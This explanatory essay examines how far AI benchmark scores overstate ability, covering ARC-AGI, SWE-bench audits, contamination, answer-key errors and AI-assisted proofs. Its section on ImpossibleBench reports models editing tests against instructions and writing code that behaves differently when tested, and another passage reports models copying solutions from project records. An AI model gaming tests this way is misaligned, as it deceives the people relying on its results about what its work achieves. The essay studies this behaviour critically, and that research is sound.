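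This looks a lot like McLellan's motor. The organisers set a limit that they expected to require a new idea, and at least one team got past 85 per cent on the public leaderboard by combining known techniques very well. The comparison is imperfect, because language models had improved greatly during the year, and new ideas may have gone into those improvements. Frieder's entry also still uses search. But if it had to attempt all 240 hidden puzzles in its twelve hours, it had the equivalent of about twelve minutes on one graphics card for each, so it cannot have relied on the kind of spending that o3 needed. The limit does not include the cost of training the language model.

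### Games without instructions

The organisers had already moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which they released in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by making moves. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline, which comes from people playing each game for the first time:

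score for a level = (human moves / AI moves)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. This formula is closer to Chollet's definition than a success rate is, because each move is a piece of experience. It also penalises blind trial and error in the game. But the score doesn't count thinking between moves, so a system can search within its own reasoning as much as its developer will pay for.

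The best commercial model scored 0.5 per cent at launch, and the models were failing to finish most levels. *ARC AGI 3 explainer*, an unsigned web page, records a complaint that the squared penalty for extra moves was included to produce low scores. The penalty does lower scores, but it cannot explain scores this low. The organisers stop a model when it has used five times the baseline number of moves, and a level completed at that pace still earns 4 per cent. A model that finished every level that slowly would have scored eight times as much as the leader.

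OpenAI had a stronger complaint. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent in July, the best result so far. In the official test, a model kept only its visible notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this held the model back. One of the two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations to fit its context window.

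The organisers had good reason to keep the test plain, because they had seen that a harness, the software written around a model, could add human knowledge of particular games. With one harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games, and a human player also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The organisers now publish results both ways.

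OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent without keeping its reasoning and 100 per cent when it could, Faisal reports, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard test with 81.2 per cent. The best contest entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on limited hardware. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

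Astra's results are the best evidence so far against the idea that high scores come only from expensive search. With its reasoning kept and its effort set to maximum, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it cannot have been trying moves at random. In the standard test, the run with the most reasoning also scored higher and cost less than the run with none (62.7 per cent for about $26,000, against 35.2 per cent for about $50,000). It probably cost less because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns, and the developer pays for every turn.

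Astra was still expensive compared with people. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game for the 55 games in that hidden set. The organisers paid their human players about $13 per game attempted. The organisers had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, and they acknowledge that they were wrong.

### Did the ability fall short, or did the target move?

Sceptics can read each new version of the test as an admission that passing the previous one did not show general reasoning. The organisers themselves suspect that practice on similar puzzles inflated scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Models that had done well on those puzzles then scored less than 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

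That drop is weaker evidence than it looks. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to explore and discover a goal, which the earlier versions did not, so a system could reason well about the old puzzles and still fail the new games. The restriction on memory also lowered the scores. A better test would be a new set of ordinary ARC puzzles, as easy for people as the old ones, but made by different designers and with unfamiliar kinds of rules. The code for the winning programs from 2026 is public, so anyone could run them unchanged on the new puzzles. The sceptics would be wrong about ARC-AGI-2 if Chen's program still scored about 90 per cent, and right if it fell to 40 per cent while people did as well as before.

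The opposite complaint is that the organisers move the target whenever somebody reaches it. Their own report calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", and when they launched ARC-AGI-3 they said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. But Chollet did name a stopping point in December 2024. He wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each version of the benchmark is another attempt to find such tasks, so replacing one that AI has mastered is consistent with that standard.

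ARC-AGI-4, which the organisers plan to launch in early 2027, will test this defence. If ordinary people find it easy and the best models fail even when they can keep their reasoning, the complaint about moving targets will be much weaker. But the new version is supposed to measure whether AI can come up with new ideas, and many people would find that hard too. If most human testers fail, the organisers will have replaced Chollet's standard with a stricter one.

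## How far do AI benchmark scores overstate ability?

The ARC-AGI-3 games demanded skills that the ARC puzzles didn't, so the fall in scores between them doesn't show how far the puzzle scores had overstated the models' reasoning. Researchers get a clearer answer when they keep the task the same and recheck the results with a stricter method, which they have done most thoroughly for software repair.

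### Fixes that pass the tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. One report is about a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that made it search its database for a user even when nobody had supplied a username. The model receives the report and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed the bug, and must write its own fix.

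A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, and nobody reads the fix itself.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of how well AI can program.

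In real projects, a fix also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares passing the tests with satisfying a maintainer. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects and took 95 tasks from those projects. Five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, made 475 attempts at the tasks, of which 265 (56 per cent) passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed those 265 and 31 that had failed, and said whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell them which fixes came from AI.

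Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 fixes to review that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. The adjusted rate averaged about 32 per cent, 24 percentage points below the average test score of about 56 per cent. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

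The adjustment matters a lot, but it depends on only 47 human fixes, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. That would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Still, the maintainers' fussiness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted every fix judged more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, adjusted scores were only about half the test scores.

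The maintainers rejected some passing fixes because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, even though they worked. Only the first group is evidence against the claim that a model can repair bugs, so the gap for that claim must be smaller than 24 points. The full gap applies to the broader claim that a model can do a programmer's job unaided.

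Even that comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose fix is rejected usually reads the comments and tries again. METR says that it has not found a limit on what the models can do, and that better instructions might remove many of the faults. But the study also favored the models in one way, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply.

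It is not clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the estimate is imprecise. When METR kept only the models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, and nobody has repeated the study on the same tasks with the models of late 2026.

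### Right answers that fail the tests

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict. One task was to make a diagram-drawing program take account of some extra information in the code. The human fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the tests look for a function of that name. The task description never mentions the name, so a good fix with a differently named function fails.

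Other tests check for work the task didn't ask for. In one case, the human fix dealt with three separate bugs in a mathematical function, but the task described only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty. If all the tasks outside the audit are sound, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. That is still more than the 5 to 10 per cent estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

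If those 82 tasks really were impossible, no honest programmer could score much above 84 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The faults therefore made the models look worse than they were and left very little room for a better model to score higher.

A model can still pass a faulty task if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the report did not clearly specify. According to its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 added the setting because hidden tests would probably check for it. The reasoning also mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced the setting.

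OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying the approach to draw out memorized material. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of the original material for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the report and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

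This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking the questions and could have given something away, although OpenAI used a second model to check for that in the strongest cases. The 31 nearly impossible tasks allow a rough estimate. They account for 6.2 percentage points, so if GPT-5.2 passed all of them from memory, its score was at least that much too high. It may have passed some by guessing, and memory may also have helped it on ordinary tasks, where the effect would be much harder to notice.

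OpenAI concluded that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to it, and stopped reporting scores. This conclusion is strong for evidence that doesn't measure the effect directly. But OpenAI had created the benchmark and promoted it for a year and a half, so it had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers judged 200 tasks to be broken after AI agents investigated the suspicious ones. In a separate review, with five human engineers assigned to each task, the count was 249.

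The broken tasks distort scores in both directions. The engineers thought that in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. In the review led by AI agents, the figure was 4.1 per cent. The other common faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which usually penalise good work.

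In the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, someone who audited the whole set alone estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of its tasks are unsolvable. The auditor complains that some tasks measure a model's ability to read the maintainers' minds, "or to have memorized them".

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is hard to reconcile with the larger estimates of how many tasks are broken. If about a quarter of the tasks rejected every correct fix, a model could score at most about 75 per cent without cheating, yet the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. One explanation is that many of the broken tasks reject only some correct fixes, so a model that writes conventional code will often pass them. The other is that models got information the tasks left out from somewhere else.

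According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Neither account gives the number of points that copying added.

### Asking the maintainers first

Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent called Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed the faults that would make them reject a fix. A fix with any of these faults scores zero, and other fixes earn marks for quality. Cognition reports, in an assessment of its own product, that FrontierCode passes bad fixes 81 per cent less often than SWE-Bench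 Pro does. In the earlier formula, that means a lower r, the pass rate for systems without the capability.

The second version, released in October 2026, has 132 tasks. On average, the human fixes change 89 per cent more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter. The table gives the scores that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports for both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
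|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The six models' scores spanned only eight points on version 1.1 but 22 on version 2.0. The newer tasks are harder, so every model should score lower on them. We can't tell from the scores whether the gap widened because harder tasks brought out real differences that the easier ones hid, or because some developers had fitted their models more closely to the older kind of task.

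The gap between Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5 per cent and a higher score on another benchmark does not measure exaggeration, because the tasks are different. The score is also better than it looks. A fix with a disqualifying fault scores zero and no fix can score more than 100 per cent, so an average of 45.5 per cent means that at least 45.5 per cent of the fixes had no fault that would make a maintainer refuse them. These fixes were large changes to real projects, made without human feedback.

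### Tests that contradict the instructions

METR's maintainers found fixes that passed the tests but were incomplete or careless. A model may also pass by targeting the tests instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking is hard to count on an ordinary benchmark because a hacked success gets the same score as a real one.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) got around this in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a program that recognises prime numbers and the altered test requires it to answer that 7 is not prime, a program that follows the instructions will fail. The researchers told the models not to change the tests and to follow the instructions where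 the two conflicted, so a model could pass only by disobeying.

The researchers used a language model to make two altered versions of each task. The "one-off" version changed the expected answer in one test. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that required a different answer to the same question, so no normal program could pass both. For SWE-bench, they threw out any altered task that the original human fix could still pass.

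On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off versions and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting versions. Some models edited the tests, although they were told not to, and others wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested. Some of the one-off passes may be innocent, because a programmer who sees a single test disagree with the instructions could reasonably suspect that the instructions are out of date. That explanation doesn't fit the conflicting versions, in which two tests contradict each other.

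These percentages don't measure how much SWE-bench scores are inflated. Zhong and colleagues let the models read and edit the tests, as programmers often can at work, whereas SWE-bench hides them. When the experimenters hid the tests, violations fell almost to zero. The models in the experiment also had no honest way to pass. A model that can solve an ordinary task has much less reason to cheat, so the risk is greatest on the tasks it can't solve.

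The rate also depended heavily on the task, the instructions and the model. On the shorter puzzles, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions. On the conflicting puzzles, its rate was 92 per cent with loosely worded instructions and 1 per cent with strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test. With the same strict instructions, o3's rate was still 33 per cent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the models stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

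So in 2025 the leading models had a strong tendency to satisfy the test at the expense of the task when they had the chance, and fairly simple precautions removed much of it. The experiment did not include any 2026 models. The weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in nine of ten agent benchmarks suggest that models often have that chance, and the copying on SWE-Bench Pro shows that some have taken it.

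### Changing the question

Another way to check a score is to change the questions slightly. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 per cent of a set of published arithmetic problems, and a researcher then changes the names and numbers but not the method of solution. A model that can do the arithmetic should still score about 95 per cent. If this one scores 80, it may have memorised some of the original problems.

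But the drop can have other causes. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Replacing them with random numbers makes the problems harder, even for people who have never seen the originals. Researchers therefore need to check whether the altered set is harder, for instance by giving both sets to human volunteers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test with altered questions, was instead designed to measure how reliably models do things that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. It has 544 questions in families of four, each made up of a new question and close variants of it. The researchers tested 18 models from several companies.

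The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of single questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across a whole family of questions, the average for these five fell to 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

Simple arithmetic explains much of that fall. To pass a family, a model must answer at least four questions correctly. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, will get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The actual average is only about three points lower. The result is a useful warning for anyone who needs an AI system to be right every time, but it is not evidence that the models had learned particular questions and failed when the wording changed.

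It couldn't have been strong evidence of that anyway, because the questions were all new and there were no famous originals to memorise. The sample also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that people would find absurd. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were on questions about what a picture shows, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

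Weaker models were far less consistent. In the study, the gap between passing a family at least some of the time and passing it reliably was between 8 and 20 points for the best five models and 80 points for the weakest of the 18. That suggests the problem shrinks as models improve, but the study only compared stronger models with weaker ones. Testing this directly would require giving the same original and altered questions to several generations of models.

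The image-generation bet between Alexander and Vitor led to an informal version of this check, in which GPT-4o did no worse on new prompts of similar difficulty.

### When the answer key is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known attempt to write questions that would stay hard for AI for a long time. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created it because leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on older tests, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, competing for shares of a $500,000 prize pool. Scale AI says the makers used AI search tools to find questions that a web search might answer, then checked these by hand and removed the easy ones.

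Questions at the edge of human knowledge are hard to mark, and specialists have disputed some of the exam's official answers. If an official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Suppose that 50 of the official answers in a test of 1,000 questions are wrong, and that a model can answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly. It would lose 35 points on the faulty questions and score 66.5 per cent, while a model that could answer every question correctly would score 95 per cent.

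A model therefore loses more points to errors in the answer key as it improves. When models scored below 10 per cent, a few such errors made almost no difference. Near the top of the scale, they account for many of the remaining failures, as they did with the 138 tasks that o3 found hard. Selecting questions because models fail them tends to keep the faulty ones, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

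Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also inflate the score of a model that has memorised the key. A model can score 100 per cent only by repeating those errors, so a very high score is a reason to suspect memorisation.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the leading models on it in October. The overall scores were 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 64 for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 per cent on reasoning, but 58 and 50 per cent on knowledge. Because the overall score combines these two very different results, quoting it as a measure of reasoning would understate Claude Opus 5.5 by 10 points and GPT-6 Astra by 14.

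Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the models answer each question once, without tools, and that another AI model checks their answers against a key. With 1,000 questions, luck alone can move a score by about three points in either direction. The questions are public, so later models may learn them.

On the original exam, Claude Fable 5 scored 53 per cent in June, according to Artificial Analysis. In 9 per cent of the tasks it refused or another model took over, so its score isn't a pure measure of what it knew. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The difference between these scores doesn't show the effect of the corrected answers, because the models and test conditions differed and the new set has a different balance of questions. Measuring that effect would require running one model on the same questions and marking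 its answers with both the old and new keys.

### How common are these weaknesses?

Bean and colleagues reviewed a much wider range of benchmarks than the famous, closely scrutinized ones discussed so far. They began with 46,114 articles from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, searched for those about language-model benchmarks, and used a language model to narrow the list to 522. A team of 29 specialists read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

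As reported earlier, only about half of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31 per cent of the articles compared the test with a more realistic setting. METR made this kind of comparison for SWE-bench, but most benchmarks were published without one, so nobody had even a rough idea of the gap between their scores and performance in realistic settings. Only 16 per cent of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many published rankings may partly reflect luck.

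Researchers can't tell how far a score overstates an ability unless they agree on what the ability is. More than a fifth of the articles did not define the ability they set out to measure. Among those that did, almost half used a definition that other researchers dispute, such as a definition of what makes a model harmless.

Some of the weaknesses lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a correct answer may be marked wrong because of its format.

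The review counts good and bad practices but doesn't measure how many points each adds to or removes from a score, and a benchmark with no published evidence of validity may still be a good one. The reviewers also had to use judgement. Two of them coded the same article in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review includes no articles from after 2024, so it can't show whether benchmark makers have improved since.

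### How large is the gap?

The table lists the estimates that can be expressed in percentage points. Several are upper limits, which assume that every affected task changed the result.

| Test | What the closer look considered | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, models of 2024 and 2025 | Whether maintainers would accept the fix | About 24 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 | Nearly impossible tasks that it solved | Up to 6 points too high from these tasks alone |
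| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 audit | Faulty tasks that reject good fixes | Up to 16 points too low |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Tests that cover too little | Up to 4 to 9 points too high |
| Humanity's First Exam, best five models | Consistency across four similar questions | About 11 points lower, mostly because four answers must be right |

The largest gap comes from a change in standard, from passing a set of tests to producing work that a maintainer would accept. One of the best available estimates puts that gap at 24 points, for models that are now a year or more old. The effects closer to error or cheating are smaller where they have been measured, and they partly cancel. Leaked answers may have raised GPT-5.2's score by six points, on a benchmark whose faults could lower the score of a model that hadn't seen the answers by up to 16.

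The faults and leaks don't cancel out reliably. The faults lower every model's score, while the leaks raise only the scores of models exposed to the answers, so a model that has memorised answers can rank above one that is better at programming. The combination also makes high prize thresholds risky. If 16 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified reject good fixes, a prize for scoring 90 per cent could be won only by a system that had been exposed to some of the answers or was very lucky at guessing them.

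The choice of questions can change a score just as much, even without any errors. Artificial Analysis scores models on 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in the CritPt v2 benchmark. It removed the other 30, which seven leading models solved every time. GPT-6 Astra gets 72 per cent on the remaining 40. It would probably also solve the 30 easy ones, which would give it 84 per cent on the full set. Both scores would be correct, but neither alone measures how good the model is at physics.

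Some closer checks have found little or no gap. METR's maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests on 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately searched among the hardest tasks. Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode 2.0 with its own software and got 46 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both within a point of Cognition's figures. That is good evidence that Cognition reported its results fairly, although both used the same tasks and marking rules.

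## Does it matter if a result needed no new method?

McLellan's motor had none of the faults that maintainers found in AI-written software. Its only shortcoming was that McLellan built it without a new technique. Whether that matters depends on why a sponsor wants the product.

Someone who needs the product itself has no reason to care how the winner made it. Patients don't prefer a drug because it came from a new branch of chemistry. They might reasonably prefer an older kind of drug, since doctors know more about what can go wrong with it.

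The lack of a new method does matter to a sponsor who wants a technique, because a technique is valuable mostly for making the next product easier to build. McLellan's second motor probably took him nearly as long as his first, so if Feynman was paying for an easier way to build the next motor, he didn't get one. In that case, the prize could fairly be called a partial failure, though McLellan wasn't to blame.

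Sponsors of AI tests usually want to learn what a system can do beyond the test, rather than to get a product or a technique. They already know the answers to their puzzles. They can't learn much about the system's other abilities from the age of its method, because an old method that works on hundreds of new problems shows more capability than a brilliant new one that works once.

### The AI effect

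The complaint that a machine succeeded in the wrong way is common enough in AI to have a name, the AI effect. It is the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described it in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, writing that critics greet each success by saying that it isn't thinking. In the same year, Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." He credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said that he had been talking about intelligence, not AI, so his remark was about how people think of their own minds.

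The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) made fun of the habit in November in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive 2021 name for language models, suggesting that they repeat patterns without understanding. Many readers missed the joke and scolded him for belittling systems that had just proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

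The AI effect is a mistake when the machine's success is the only evidence against the test. The argument is then circular, because anyone who assumes that machines can't think will conclude that a test a machine passed never required thought, and no result could change their mind.

People sometimes set a bad test and discover the fault only when a machine passes it. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Anyone could confirm this without looking at its match against Garry Kasparov, so the limitation was a good reason to think less of chess as a test of general intelligence.

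### Did anyone object beforehand?

One way to tell a correction from an excuse is to check whether anyone raised the objection before the win. McCarthy complained in 1989 that computer chess was neglecting science, eight years before Deep Blue's victory. Hofstadter warned about the pronoun puzzles eight years before programs solved them. Vitor called the picture prompts too easy only after losing a bet on them, although the founder of Surge AI had questioned them a year earlier.

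Feynman does worse on this test than McCarthy, because the earliest clear record that he hoped for a new technique dates from after the prize was won. But he still paid the prize, so he was hardly making excuses.

An objection raised only after a machine passes a benchmark can still be right, although the timing is evidence about the objector's motives. Nobody could have complained that empty replies pass some of the airline tasks until somebody tried it. A late objection needs evidence beyond the fact that a machine passed, and in the airline case that evidence was easy to produce.

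Even an early objection is useful only if the objector describes what would satisfy them, as Chollet did when he named a stopping point for the ARC tests. The objection that no machine will ever really understand anything is worthless because it applies to every possible result.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test case for this question, because a checked proof leaves no doubt that a problem has been solved as stated. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), it became clear in mid-May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

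That month an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture by showing that a set of points in a plane can have more pairs exactly one unit apart than he had thought possible. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It said that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other formulas of the same kind can undo them. To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant and shows that two different inputs give the same output, so no formula can recover the input from the output. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian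 conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that involve three variables each. A program must decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The best earlier methods took about 1.3ⁿ, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth.

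McLellan won Feynman's prize without a new method, but no one can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis that way. A refutation has to show that a faster algorithm exists, so the result is itself a new method, though its parts may be familiar. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic's own refutation, reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

The last two problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the solution breaks down after a finite time. OpenAI showed in September that it can (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The official problem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. In November,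 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that a flow can blow up with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's.

On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates the count by about 130. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is under 550, and it sets a similarly tight limit for larger numbers. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions.

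He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step of an argument follows from earlier ones. A person only needs to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. The next day, independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that support Lean then endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis.

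The results differ much more in how well they are understood than in how certain they are. One result in the table is about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction.

| Result | How people checked it | How far people had understood it by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | Nine mathematicians verified the proof | Well enough to verify it |
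| Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions | A short calculation | Tao had published an explanation |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Lean | Researchers had found simpler proofs |
| Euler equations can blow up without an outside force | Lean | A readable proof existed |
| Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force | Lean | The strategy was clear but the paper was rough |
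| Riemann hypothesis proved | Lean, with several checking programs | Hardly at all |

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the simpler proofs appeared within days. Lean had already checked the original, so they didn't make the result more certain, but a simpler proof is easier to teach and adapt. Somebody, perhaps with an AI system's help, also had to work out which parts of the argument were necessary.

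### New tools, or old ones used well?

In 2000, the mathematician Charles Fefferman ended his official description of the Navier–Stokes problem with a prediction like Feynman's. He wrote that standard methods seemed inadequate and that a solution would probably need "some deep, new ideas".

There were new ideas, but people had some of them before AI finished the work. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) describes one approach, which he credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They start with a flow and add a small, much finer ripple. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, just in time to amplify another, finer ripple. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the flow blows up at the end of that time.

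Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this for similar equations only with an outside force that was too rough. In September, with a lot of help from AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth for several important equations, including Euler's. This resembles McLellan's win because they pushed a known approach further than its inventors had.

Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their November proof, for fluids with no outside force, also took a route experts had expected. A computer finds a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

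It is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains a new method. Tao's first impression is that it uses the full power of two large bodies of existing work, the Langlands program (which connects number theory with the study of symmetry) and arithmetic geometry (which applies geometry to whole-number equations). Alpöge's account suggests that something in the combination was new. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

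The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", a move the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but it proved to be strong. The comparison may turn out to be right, but Go players could see the move, and so far hardly anyone can see what Claude's suggestion did.

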